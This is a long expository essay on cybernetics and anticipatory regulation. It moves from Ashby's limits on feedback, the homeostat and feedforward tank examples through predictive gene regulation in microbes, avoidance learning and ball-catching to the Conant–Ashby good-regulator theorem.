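Ashby argued in 1956 that feedback in general starts to correct a disturbance only after the disturbance has begun to take effect. A mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike has reacted to a threat. A water-bath with a thermostat cannot do this, because it gets no information about an approaching cold flask until the flask has started to cool the water. In Ashby's other example, the body makes extra red blood cells after a long shortage of oxygen. The trigger is the shortage itself, whether it was caused by heart disease or a move to a high altitude.

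In both examples, the regulator gets information about the disturbance only through the variable it is supposed to hold steady. Ashby concluded that such a regulator cannot be perfect. The steadier it holds the variable, the less information it gets about the disturbance, and if it held the variable completely constant, it would have nothing to respond to.

Ashby also stated the argument formally, but left out the proof as "easily shown". He assumed that under any one fixed action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, and that the outcome alone determines the regulator's action. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, the regulator would respond to both with the same action. But under the same action they must lead to different outcomes, so this is impossible. There are therefore as many different outcomes as disturbances, and Ashby concluded that the regulator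 achieves no regulation at all.

The tank with proportional control fits this proof. With a gain of 0.9, the water settles at x = d, so a stream that cools twice as fast leaves the water 2 degrees too cold, and anyone can work out the disturbance from the thermometer. But the error is only a tenth of what it would be without the heater. "No regulation" is too strong a description of what the heater does, because the proof depends only on the number of different outcomes, not on how bad they are.

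The proof does not apply to the tank with integral control, because the present outcome no longer determines the action. At x = 0 the heater may be supplying 1 extra degree per minute or 2, depending on what has happened before. Every constant stream within the heater's power can therefore end in the same outcome, zero error. A regulator informed only by error can be perfect if perfection means reaching the right final temperature against a constant disturbance.

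Ashby's conclusion holds again if the outcome is the whole temperature record. The tank's equation can be rearranged as

d = dx/dt + 0.1x − u

Two different disturbances cannot leave identical temperature records if the regulator starts in the same condition, follows fixed rules and reads only the temperature. If the records were identical, the regulator would have acted identically, so everything on the right side of the equation would be the same, and therefore the disturbances would be too. A stream that cools the tank at 1 degree per minute leaves a dip of 0.74 degrees, and one that cools it at 2 degrees per minute leaves a dip of 1.47 degrees. Only an undisturbed tank can have a record with no dip or rise. More memory or computing power would not change this as long as the thermometer in the tank is the regulator's only source of information.

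Memory helps when a disturbance repeats. A controller that has recorded a fall in temperature at noon every day for a week could use those earlier errors to start heating just before noon on the eighth day. If the valve stays shut that day, the water becomes too warm, so the two cases still differ in the record. If a disturbance has no precedent, the controller can respond only after the temperature changes.

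Feedback acts only after an error has occurred, and how much this matters depends on whether small errors do harm. Ashby points out that a land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst. An animal that drinks when it is halfway there survives, though it may have been uncomfortable. Its response to the small error prevents a large one. Feedback can therefore prevent serious damage without anticipation if the variable changes gradually and the correction is quick enough. It fails when the first error the system detects is already serious, as when a mouse feels the cat only when the claws strike.

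### The homeostat

All of these regulators rely on someone having connected them correctly. If an electrician reverses the connection between the thermometer and the heater, cold water reduces the heating, and the tank obeys

dx/dt = −0.1x + 0.9x = 0.8x

Water that starts a tenth of a degree too cold is then 5 degrees too cold after just under five minutes. The heater cannot detect that its own response is the cause.

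*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) described a machine that could replace a bad connection. Ashby wanted to know how a mechanical brain could learn, and especially why learning usually improves behaviour. For example, a kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, sniff it or walk almost into it, but later it sits at a comfortable distance. A student using a compound microscope for the first time has to push the slide to the right to centre an object seen on the right. This reverses the usual relation between hand and eye, and the student needs a few days to become coordinated.

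Ashby's homeostat has four units. Each has a pivoted magnet on top and sends out a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from its central position. The current passes through coils in the other three units, which turn their magnets, and it can also act on the unit that produced it. A switch on each input sets the direction of its effect, and a second control sets the strength of that effect.

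Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives Ashby's equation for the machine. If xᵢ is the deviation of magnet i, then

d²xᵢ/dt² = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄) − j(dxᵢ/dt)

The left side is the magnet's acceleration. Each weight a gives the strength and direction of one unit's effect on another, h scales these effects, and the last term is drag. With some sets of weights, all four magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others a slight movement grows until the magnets swing far to one side.

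This network of currents is the first feedback loop, and a second loop changes the weights. When a magnet deviates by about 45 degrees, a relay closes and starts a stepping switch, which moves from one position to the next until the magnet returns within the limit. Each unit's switch has 25 positions, so the four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. The switches step through them in a fixed order, so the trials are random only in that their order is unrelated to what will work.

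Ashby first tested a single unit whose output fed back into itself. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned. He then reversed the connection, and the magnet moved past its limit. The switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. After a second reversal, the switch went through three settings that failed before reaching one that worked.

With two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to the stepping switch. When he reversed the connection under his control, the magnets again moved away from the centre until the switch found a setting that reversed the other connection, cancelling his change. In the recording, an upward stroke of magnet 2 produced an upward stroke of magnet 1 before the setting changed and a downward one afterwards. The machine had detected only that a magnet was too far from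 the centre, not that Ashby had reversed a connection.

### What ultrastability can and cannot cope with

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. An ordinary stable system has one permanent pattern of behaviour, which returns it to its target set. An ultrastable system switches to a new pattern whenever the current one carries its variables past their limits, and stops switching when it reaches a pattern that keeps them within those limits.

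Under this principle, the tank's heater would have to choose a new gain at random whenever the water was more than 5 degrees from its target. If the only choices were 0.9 in the right direction and 0.9 in the wrong one, the heater would need two draws on average to find the right one. But if it draws once a minute, a single wrong draw takes the water from 5 degrees off target to 11.

The second loop can cope with a disturbance nobody foresaw because it responds whenever a variable passes its limit, whatever the cause. Ashby tested this with complications he thought of only after building the machine. In one test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, which forced them to move together. Three connected units that had been stable became unstable, and the switches moved on until they reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby removed the fibre, the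 machine became unstable again, which showed that the new setting depended on the fibre.

In the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) relates the two loops to two kinds of disturbance. The first loop corrects for frequent small pushes to the system's variables. Occasionally, the conditions in which that loop works also change, and the second loop then has to find a new arrangement. In Di Paolo's simulation-style test of this idea, neurons in a light-seeking robot altered their connections whenever their activity became too high or too low. The robot had evolved only under normal vision. When its left and right sensors were swapped, it became unstable, its connections began to change, and it eventually moved toward the light again.

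An ordinary automatic pilot must be connected carefully to the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aeroplane. If it is connected in reverse, it increases every roll and keeps doing so to the very end. Ashby held that an ultrastable pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". This is safe only if the aeroplane can survive a roll large enough to trigger the search, and then every failed attempt until one works.

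The number of attempts can also become very large. Suppose that each part of a system has an even chance of getting a suitable setting on each attempt, and that the system works only if every part has one. Four parts would need 16 attempts on average, while 20 would need about a million, or twelve days at one attempt per second. Ashby estimated that stabilizing a system of a thousand variables requires adjusting at least a thousand parameters, but that a designer would have to specify only about six things if the system were ultrastable. The designer has less to do, but the machine still has to find the other settings by trial. Ashby did not think the principle was enough by itself, and later chapters of *Design for a Brain* deal with its inadequacy in systems whose variables are all active all the time.

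An ultrastable search also stops at any setting that keeps the variables within their limits, whether or not the builder wanted that setting. Battle put a two-unit homeostat in control of a wheeled robot and required it to stay where a lamp gave enough light. Every three seconds, the robot checked whether it had passed a limit and, if so, changed its weights at random. A setting counted as stable if it lasted a full minute. Many of the settings it found made the robot spin on the spot, which keeps the light level constant. Another made it circle the lamp in reverse once every 6.7 seconds. If the robot strayed too far during the search, a separate routine brought it back to a fixed distance from the lamp, so the second loop was not solely responsible for keeping it in range.

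Di Paolo asks how an "essential" variable can go out of bounds without killing the organism, and in what sense it is essential if the organism survives. Ashby's answer, in *Design for a Brain*, is to place the limits that trigger the search inside the limits of survival. If the search starts when body temperature reaches 39 °C, for instance, the organism has some time before its temperature becomes fatal. Setting the trigger closer to the normal value reduces the harm done before the search starts, but the system will more often discard an arrangement that would have corrected the error on its own.

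An ultrastable system responds later than an ordinary thermostat, because its second loop acts only when its variable reaches a limit. However, the behavior it settles on may respond early. A kitten that has come too close to a fire may end up with a connection from the sight of the flames to its legs, so that next time it stops before it feels pain. The homeostat has no sensor that could supply such a warning, and the kitten has to be hurt, or nearly hurt, before it starts to use its sight in this way.

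### Does feedback amount to purpose?

Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological", a word for behaviour directed at an end, to mean purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This was a stronger claim than saying that feedback corrects errors.

Taylor objected that the 1943 paper's underlying test of purpose, an apparent aim at a final condition, was far too broad. According to Nahas, Taylor's counterexamples included a roulette wheel with a weight attached and a clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January. Each reaches a definite final condition, but nobody would ordinarily say that either had a purpose. Taylor also noted that, under the paper's definition of behaviour, a perfectly static object counts as behaving if other objects move around it.

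Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their general approach in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor. But Nahas reports that they revised their classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This change accepts Taylor's roulette wheel as purposeful and removes the rule that had excluded a ball in a bowl from purposeful behaviour.

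Taylor was right that reaching a final condition does not make behaviour purposeful, but his examples count less against the narrower class of behaviour controlled by feedback, because neither object uses error-correcting feedback. If someone moves the hands of the broken clock away from midnight, nothing brings them back. The weighted wheel does return, but only because of gravity, and it has no link between a measurement and a correction that anyone could cut.

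Rosenblueth and Wiener also offered an example, which The Things We Do quotes. A car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls, rather than a human driver, steered it. As long as the car only follows the man, there may be none. But a driver with this purpose could also park outside the man's house and wait, whereas a mechanism that only steers toward its target has no other method. The difference would appear in behaviour, as Rosenblueth and Wiener required of any test of purpose, but only if someone changed the situation.

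Nahas objects that the goal of a torpedo or thermostat comes from the person who made or uses it. The philosopher Hans Jonas described this as the difference between serving a purpose and carrying one out. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already doubted in 1917 that a device like a thermostat acts for the sake of anything. He argued that purpose requires learning, in which one tendency keeps an animal trying and determines what counts as success, while the actions it tries are the means.

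Nahas finds that this emphasis on learning did not carry over into the cybernetic definition of purpose. The homeostat still comes closer to Perry's account than a thermostat does. It changes settings until one keeps it within its limits, and it keeps that setting because it worked. But Ashby chose the 45-degree limits, and the machine's survival does not depend on staying within them.

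## Acting on a warning without planning

Ashby distinguished reacting to a threat from reacting to the disaster itself. A mouse can escape a cat because it sees the cat well before the claws reach its back. The thermostat in a water-bath can respond to a cold flask only once the temperature has fallen, which is the disaster it is meant to prevent.

A system can therefore act on a warning if a signal arrives far enough ahead of the disturbance to leave time for a response. Ashby saw several familiar arrangements as ways to gain this time. Sheathed nerve fibres carry messages to the brain faster, a sense of smell lets an animal detect a body before touching it, and a cable lets a port prepare for a perishable cargo still at sea. Earthquake alarms work on the same principle. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second and take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres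 away, while a radio message from a detector near the source arrives almost at once. High-speed trains in Japan brake automatically in response to such a message. This requires only a link from the detector to the brakes, and nothing on the train has to compare what would happen with and without braking.

### A valve sensor and a heater

Feedforward control, which acts on a signal of the disturbance instead of an error, needs a rule for turning the signal into an action. For the tank with a sensor on its valve, the rule is

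u = −(expected d)

An open valve means d = −1, so the heater adds 1 degree per minute from minute 5. The error is always zero, which a regulator that reads only the thermometer cannot achieve.

The result is only as good as the number in the rule. If the heater supplies 0.9 degrees per minute instead of 1, a tenth of the cold remains:

dx/dt = −0.1x − 0.1

The water settles 1 degree below its target and stays there, because the heater has no information about the water. Adding proportional feedback with a gain of 0.9 gives

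dx/dt = −x − 0.1

and the water settles only 0.1 degrees too cold. An unregulated tank would have cooled by 10 degrees. Feedforward removes nine-tenths of that error, and feedback removes nine-tenths of the remainder.

Timing errors also matter. If the heater starts a minute late, the water cools by 0.95 degrees, and without feedback the tank then takes ten minutes to recover 63% of the loss. The table gives the lasting error in four situations.

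| Situation | Feedforward alone | Proportional feedback alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opens, signal matches the cold exactly | None | 1 degree too cold | None |
| Valve opens, signal understates the cold by 10% | 1 degree too cold | 1 degree too cold | 0.1 degrees too cold |
| Valve opens, but no cold water comes | 10 degrees too warm | None | 1 degree too warm |
| Equally strong cold from another source, no signal | 10 degrees too cold | 1 degree too cold | 1 degree too cold |

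In the third row, the warning made control of the tank worse. Feedforward also can't respond to a disturbance that its sensor doesn't detect, or distinguish between disturbances that produce the same signal. If the valve can release a weak or a strong stream but the sensor reports only "open", no single heater setting cancels both. Ashby stated the general limit that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

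Feedforward has another advantage when the heater is slow to respond. At a lag of 3 minutes, feedback needs a low gain, such as 0.3, to avoid growing swings, which leaves the water 2.5 degrees too cold. A feedforward correction that falls 10% short would reduce this error to 0.25 degrees without bringing the swings back, because the tank's temperature has no effect on the valve.

### The objection that feedback does the tuning

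A common objection is that feedforward works only inside a feedback loop. Someone has to find out that an open valve requires 1 degree per minute rather than 0.9, and correct the figure when scale builds up in the pipe or the heater ages. On this view, every supposed case of pure feedforward has a feedback loop around it, even if the loop is only a human operator who adjusts the settings.

The reflex that steadies our gaze fits this description. When the head turns, organs in the inner ear measure the turn, and the eyes rotate the opposite way within about a hundredth of a second. Vision is roughly ten times slower, so the eyes cannot be responding to the image slipping. But when people put on magnifying spectacles, the image slips and the world seems to move whenever they move their heads, and over some days the brain uses this error to change the strength of the reflex.

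Good settings usually come from trial and error, as the objection says, but that doesn't make the response itself feedback. Suppose a technician checks the tank after each opening of the valve and raises the heater's setting by 0.05 for every degree the tank is still too cold. The setting goes from 0.9 to 0.95, then to 0.975, and the error halves each time. The technician's corrections use errors from past openings, but the heater's response to the present opening uses only the valve. If the technician leaves, the heater keeps cancelling the cold until the pipe or the heater changes. An engineer could also calculate the setting from the flow and temperature of the water, without trial and error.

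Feedforward therefore needs a source for its settings and a way to update them if conditions change over time. In living things, natural selection can be that source. The failures of an organism's ancestors then set the link between warning and response, so the organism may respond correctly to a threat it has never met.

### Bacteria that prepare for the gut

When a mammal swallows the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the cell warms to 37 °C immediately and runs short of oxygen later, as it passes into the gut. Warmth is therefore a possible warning of low oxygen. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, tested whether the bacterium uses this warning. They warmed cultures from 25 °C to 37 °C while keeping oxygen plentiful and measured the activity of genes across the genome. The cells turned down genes for respiration with oxygen and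 turned up those for an enzyme that works better when oxygen is scarce, which seems like the wrong response for cells with plenty of oxygen.

Across the genome, the response to warming had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to losing oxygen. The correlations for ultraviolet light and salt stress were −0.06 and 0.11, so the overlap is unlikely to be a general reaction to stress. To test whether it was a fixed by-product of the cell's chemistry, Tagkopoulos and colleagues bred the bacteria under the opposite pattern, in which oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase had increased by more than 50%, and the correlation, measured 44 minutes after warming, had fallen from 0.39 to 0.06. The link is therefore not a chemical necessity, since selection could undo it so quickly.

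However, loss of oxygen without any warming switched on genes that protect against heat. This half of the link cannot be a forecast, because heat comes before the loss of oxygen when an animal swallows the bacterium. The cell may partly be identifying its present surroundings, with warmth and low oxygen, both signs of a gut, each strengthening the response to the other.

A simulation in the same work shows how chemistry can supply the timing. Populations of artificial cells evolved in a world where food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. In the fittest cell, one signal caused the cell to make a protein that started the preparations for feeding and also blocked their last step. When the signal stopped, the protein broke down quickly and the block lifted at about the time food appeared. The protein's decay rate set this delay, without the cell calculating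 when food would come.

### Sugars, wine and the cost of a false alarm

A link that runs only from the earlier event to the later one would be more convincing evidence of a forecast. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues looked for such links in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009) and compared them to the conditioning of Pavlov's dogs. In the gut, *E. coli* encounters the sugar lactose about three hours before another sugar, maltose. In the experiments, lactose raised the activity of the genes for using maltose to about 37% of their full response, but maltose had no effect on the genes for lactose. Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes the experiments in detail.

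The early start also helped. Cells that had spent three hours with lactose grew slightly better on maltose than cells that had not. Exposure to maltose first gave no advantage on lactose, and neither galactose nor sucrose could replace lactose as the first sugar. Three lines of bacteria that had lived on lactose for 500 generations without maltose had largely stopped preparing for maltose when exposed to lactose, although they still responded to maltose itself. We would expect this loss if early preparation helps cells when maltose follows and puts them at a disadvantage otherwise.

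Such links should exist when preparing prevents more harm, on average, than it causes. If preparing causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 10, it is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in ten is true. If it prevents only 1.7 units, about six in ten must be true. The full calculation is more complicated because an organism can prepare partially and has to maintain its preparation until the event. Mitchell's model includes both factors and predicts a partial response to lactose, which the bacteria showed. *Biological Prescience*, a 2021 review of anticipation in organisms, adds that an early start helps most when an organism's response takes a long time.

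Wine yeast may also respond in advance. Fermentation heats the yeast early on, and damaging forms of oxygen appear later, when the sugar runs out. Mitchell found that heat switched on genes that protect against the later stress, and that cells survived better when the stresses came in their natural order. But heat may itself increase these forms of oxygen inside a cell, in which case the yeast would be responding to a present problem. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* discusses this possibility but gives a reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation, which is that heat does not trigger the same protection in the related fungus *Candida albicans*. In that fungus, glucose instead increases resistance to oxidative stress before the stress arrives, which helps the fungus during infection, according to the 2023 study *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance*.

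It is not clear how common these links are. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* (2013) searched for them in another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, across 203 pairs of growth conditions, and found only two possible cases. In the stronger one, amino acids switched on genes useful for growth on gelatin, but the bacterium may be unable to tell amino acids from gelatin. An odd response is therefore not always a sign of foresight. The result is weaker evidence about sequences like the one in the gut, because two conditions chosen in a laboratory may not follow each other in nature.

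Attempts to create new links between a warning and a response have had mixed results. Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose and then to heat every day for three months. The bacteria became more resistant to heat but did not come to use maltose as a warning. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* (Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2022) reports a new link after about 850 generations of alternation between rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, a poison. Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (2017) describes yeast that came to use caffeine as a warning of a toxin in as few as 50 generations.

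Lactose triggers one fixed response, which the cell doesn't compare with any other. The Weizmann Institute, where Mitchell worked, therefore overstated the findings on sugar and yeast when it titled its 2009 announcement *Bacteria can plan ahead*. An individual bacterium also can't discover that maltose has stopped following lactose. It keeps preparing for maltose that never comes, and only its descendants may lose the response, through mutation and selection.

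### Short days before the cold

A warning can be linked to a threat only by a common cause. Short days don't make a pond freeze, but in nature short days and cold weather both result from the tilt of the Earth. For *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons* (2024), Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson grew cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, at a constant 30 °C for eight days with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, then put them all on ice. The cells from the short days survived two to three times as well as the others, and 75% of them survived two hours on ice, according to the John Innes Centre's *'Ice bucket challenge' reveals that bacteria can anticipate the seasons*.

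The cells had never been cold, so earlier cooling could not explain the difference. Cells from short days did better than cells from long days at each of three light intensities, so getting less light did not explain it either. Short days changed the fats in the cell membrane in a way that keeps it fluid at low temperatures. The advantage disappeared in mutants without the genes for the daily clock. One short day made no difference, and the full effect needed at least four.

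These cells divide every five or six hours under good conditions, and the population went through about three generations during four short days. The cells exposed to the ice were therefore descendants of those that experienced the first short day. Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024) reports that Carl Johnson, the senior researcher, compared this to monarch butterflies, which fly south and leave the return journey to their offspring. The preparation protects a line of descent, so we would miss its benefit if we looked only at individual cells.

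Researchers don't yet know how the bacteria measure day length. *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?* points out that a mechanism as simple as an hourglass might be enough, with light starting a process and a substance building up until dusk. The evidence so far comes from a single species. The experiment also shows that a false cue can trigger the response, since the bacteria prepared for winter in a warm laboratory because the lamps went off early.

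### Predictive homeostasis and allostasis

Larger organisms also use internal clocks to prepare. In 1986, the physiologist Martin Moore-Ede distinguished reactive homeostasis, which corrects a change after it occurs, from predictive homeostasis, which starts the correction before a challenge that comes at a regular time. In humans, for example, the hormone cortisol rises in the last hours of sleep, before the person has to get up.

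Daylight keeps resetting the body's clock, so the clock's phase contains information about when dawn came on previous days, and therefore about when it will probably come tomorrow. This makes it different from a heater on a timer, which does not anticipate the cold if it would have come on even in warm weather. After someone flies across eight time zones, the clock takes days to adjust, and in the meantime the body prepares for morning at the wrong time.

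Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" in 1988 to mean stability achieved through change. They objected to the idea that the body defends fixed values. Blood pressure, for instance, is low during sleep and much higher during effort, and both levels can be right for their circumstances. Sterling later made prediction central to the theory, arguing that the brain estimates what the body will need and adjusts many organs together before the need arises. The taste of food, for example, causes a small release of insulin before any of the meal's sugar enters the blood.

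Allostasis combines two claims: that a regulator changes its desired value, and that it anticipates threats. Either can be true without the other. A regulator may change its desired value without anticipating anything, as when someone turns up a thermostat after feeling cold. It may also anticipate a threat in order to hold one value constant, as the tank's heater does. Only the claim about anticipation matters for the question of timing. Some physiologists doubt that the new word was necessary, since control theory already had terms for both ideas.

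A body that relies on a cue to prepare for a disturbance is in danger if the disturbance arrives without that cue. Shepard Siegel and colleagues showed this in 1982 by giving rats repeated injections of heroin in one room and then a much larger dose. The large dose killed about a third of the rats that received it in the usual room, about two-thirds of those that received it in a different room, and nearly all of a group that had never had the drug before. Siegel's explanation was that the usual room had come to trigger bodily responses that oppose the drug, and the different room did not trigger them.

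### Avoidance learning

Animals can learn to act on a warning within their lifetimes, as the rats' bodies did, and so avoid harm. Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne (1953) put dogs in a box divided by a barrier. Ten seconds after the light above a dog went out, the floor gave a strong shock, which the dog could escape by jumping over the barrier. After a few shocks, most dogs jumped as soon as the light went out and received no more. They had no such response to the light when the experiment began, and learned it through the shocks.

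One well-known explanation, O. Hobart Mowrer's two-factor theory, treats this as a kind of feedback. The dog first learns to fear the light because it has been paired with shock, then learns to jump because jumping ends the fear. On this account, the dog corrects an existing error, its present fear, and avoids the later shock as a result. The theory explains how the habit can persist when the shock never comes. It does not easily explain why experienced animals often keep jumping with few signs of fear. Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that such animals expect no shock if they jump and a shock if they stay. This would be closer to planning, since it involves the consequences of two actions.

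The warning can even be the passage of time. Murray Sidman (1953) gave rats a brief shock every few seconds, but each press of a lever postponed the next one. No light or sound preceded the shocks, yet the rats learned to press often enough to avoid most of them.

Avoidance habits can last long after the danger has gone. When Solomon and colleagues turned off the shock, many dogs continued to jump for 200 more trials. A dog that jumps every time can't learn that the shock is off, because its experience is the same either way. Some dogs did stop after the experimenters blocked the jump with glass, which forced them to stay and discover that no shock came. A warning system can correct itself only if it can detect its false alarms. The heated tank can detect them if it has a thermometer, because when it adds heat and the expected cold never comes, the thermometer shows the error.

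An error signal alone does not explain how a system avoids a problem that has not yet begun. *Re SMTM*, a critique of a theory that puts feedback at the centre of psychology, gives the example of not drinking now to avoid needing a toilet later. The bladder is not full, so a controller that responds only to a full bladder has nothing to correct. Something must connect the drink to the later discomfort. A learned aversion to drinking before a long journey could do this, and so could thinking the journey through.

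### Derivative action and the outdoor sensor

A controller can appear to look ahead by responding to the rate at which the error changes. Engineers call this derivative action, and one early manufacturer sold it under the name "Pre-Act". Suppose that the tank's heater follows the rule

u = −0.9x − 0.9(dx/dt)

This is the same as proportional control applied to x + dx/dt, which is where the temperature would be a minute from now if it kept changing at its present rate. When the cold arrives, the water starts to cool at 0.53 degrees per minute instead of 1. After one minute it is 0.41 degrees too cold, compared with 0.63 under proportional control alone. The lasting error is still 1 degree, because dx/dt is zero once the temperature stops changing.

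Derivative action extrapolates a trend that has already started. Until minute 5 both x and its rate of change are zero, so the heater does nothing to prepare for the cold stream. Once x starts to change, the heater acts before the error becomes large. When the trend is misleading, the heater makes things worse. A downward flicker of 0.1 degrees in one second registers as a fall of 6 degrees per minute, and the heater responds with 5.4 degrees per minute of heat.

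Responding to a trend can count as anticipation if the trend is in a different variable from the one that needs protection. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, a 2015 study of yeast, found that a low or falling level of a preferred nutrient can serve as a cue that it will run out. *The cognitive cell* (2015) describes a similar response in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, which gathers into spore-bearing bodies when food becomes scarcer and stops if food becomes plentiful again. These cells react to a decline in food that has already begun, but they anticipate the threat to their survival because they act before they starve.

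A thermostat with its sensor outdoors has no feedback loop, because its heater warms the house but does not affect the sensor. It can be mistaken for ordinary feedback because it measures a temperature and adds heat when that temperature falls. In the tank example, when the surroundings cool by 10 degrees, the tank loses an extra degree per minute. A heater that adds 0.1 degrees per minute for each degree the surroundings fall would cancel this loss exactly. In a house with thick walls, the sensor would also detect the cold some hours before the inside cooled.

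The outdoor sensor gives advance warning only of the weather's effect on the house. An open window or a crowd of guests changes the indoor temperature without changing the reading. If sunlight makes the sensor read 10 degrees too high, the heater supplies 1 degree per minute too little, and the tank ends up 10 degrees too cold. Moving the sensor indoors would turn the same parts into a feedback system, which would correct for all of these errors but could not act before the indoor temperature changed.

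### How fielders catch a ball

A baseball fielder who runs to where a high ball will land appears to have predicted its path. Seville Chapman, a physicist, showed in 1968 that the fielder could do without the prediction. Suppose that the ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed v and that air resistance is negligible. For a fielder who stands where it will land, the angle α at which the ball appears above the horizon obeys

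tan α = gt/(2v)

where t is the time since the hit and g is the strength of gravity. The tangent rises at a constant rate. If the fielder stands too close to the batter, the rise speeds up, and the ball will pass overhead. If the fielder stands too far away, the rise slows down, and the ball will drop in front. The fielder can therefore run backward when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. A fielder who keeps the rise steady arrives at the landing point together with the ball.

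The formula follows from simple geometry. If the ball's initial vertical speed is w, its height is t(w − gt/2), and its remaining horizontal distance to the landing point is (2v/g)(w − gt/2). Dividing the height by the distance cancels w and leaves gt/(2v). The fielder does not need to know any of these quantities, and the same method works for a fielder who is already running.

Experiments support this kind of method. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found in the 1990s that fielders adjust their running speed as the rule requires, rather than running to the landing point and waiting. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) had people catch virtual balls whose vertical motion changed in mid-flight. The catchers' movements fitted the rule better than they fitted a prediction of the ball's path. But outfielders sometimes turn their backs on a deep ball, run, and then look up again.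 They can't correct the ball's image while they aren't looking at it, so the rule doesn't describe everything they do.

Whether the fielder anticipates depends on which variable we choose. When the ball's image speeds up or slows down, the fielder corrects that present error by ordinary feedback. These corrections also reduce, in advance, the gap there will be between glove and ball when the ball lands. They do so because of the physics of thrown objects, which the fielder doesn't have to know. With a balloon or a paper aeroplane, a steady image halfway through the flight would not show that the fielder is on course, although continued corrections might still lead to a catch.

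### Anticipating synchronization

In 2000, the physicist Henning Voss described a stranger arrangement, in which a delay lets one system run ahead of another. Let a leader follow its own law of motion, dx/dt = g(x), where x is now the leader's state and g stands for whatever the law is. A follower with state y obeys

dy/dt = g(y) + K[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

The term in brackets compares the leader's present state with the follower's state τ minutes ago. If they are equal, the correction is zero and the follower follows the same law as the leader. Since τ minutes ago the follower was where the leader is now, it must now be where the leader will be in τ minutes. If they differ, the correction pushes the follower toward a state τ minutes ahead of the leader.

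The follower's lead is limited. In the simplest case, where the leader's law neither enlarges nor shrinks small differences, the follower's errors die out only if Kτ is less than π/2. With K = 0.9 per minute, the follower can run ahead by at most about 1.7 minutes. With a longer lead it starts to swing, for the same reason as a heater that acts on old readings.

Some researchers offer anticipating synchronization as an example of "strong" anticipation, which is supposed to need no model of the environment. But the follower's equation contains g, a copy of the leader's law, so the claim depends on not counting this copy as a model. This copy lets the follower anticipate any motion that the leader's own law produces, even irregular swings, but not an outside disturbance. When a disturbance hits the leader, the follower is already in the state the leader would otherwise have reached later, and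 it starts to correct itself only when the disturbance shows in the leader's state.

Such a follower would therefore be no better than a thermometer for detecting a cold stream from a pipe. Marzena Ciszak and colleagues (2009) found a use for the method where a kick takes time to do damage. They worked with excitable systems, which, like nerve cells, produce a delayed pulse after a large enough kick. If the follower receives the same kicks as the leader and responds sooner, its pulse provides a warning that a controller can use to suppress the leader's pulse before it develops.

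## Whether a good regulator must contain a model

The follower in anticipating synchronization can run ahead of its leader because its equation contains a copy of the leader's law. Since 1970, researchers have proved several theorems that seem to imply that every system that regulates well contains something similar. If so, a thermostat and a household that buys fuel in autumn differ only in how elaborate their models are, and the distinction between feedback and planning becomes less clear. Whether every good regulator contains a model depends on what counts as a model, and the word means very different things in different theorems.

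### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that the designer of a regulator must build a model of the system, and that a brain that regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment.

Their theorem concerns what the system does (s), how the regulator responds (r) and the outcome (z), which depends on both. When a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, for example, s includes the bird's flight, r is what happens in the hunter's brain, and z is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

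H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes it as small as possible. This measure rewards constancy alone, so a heater that always keeps the tank exactly 10 degrees too warm scores as well as one that keeps it at its target.

The proof supposes that an optimal regulator, in some situation, sometimes makes a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes less equally likely overall, would then lower the entropy of the outcomes. That is impossible, because an optimal regulator already makes this entropy as low as it can be. All the responses it makes in a given situation must therefore lead to the same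 outcome, so a designer can keep one and discard the rest. This leaves a mapping, a rule that assigns one response to each situation.

For the tank, such a rule might be a short table. When the valve is shut, half open or fully open, the stream cools the water by 0, 1 or 2 degrees per minute, and the heater warms it by the same amount. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping".

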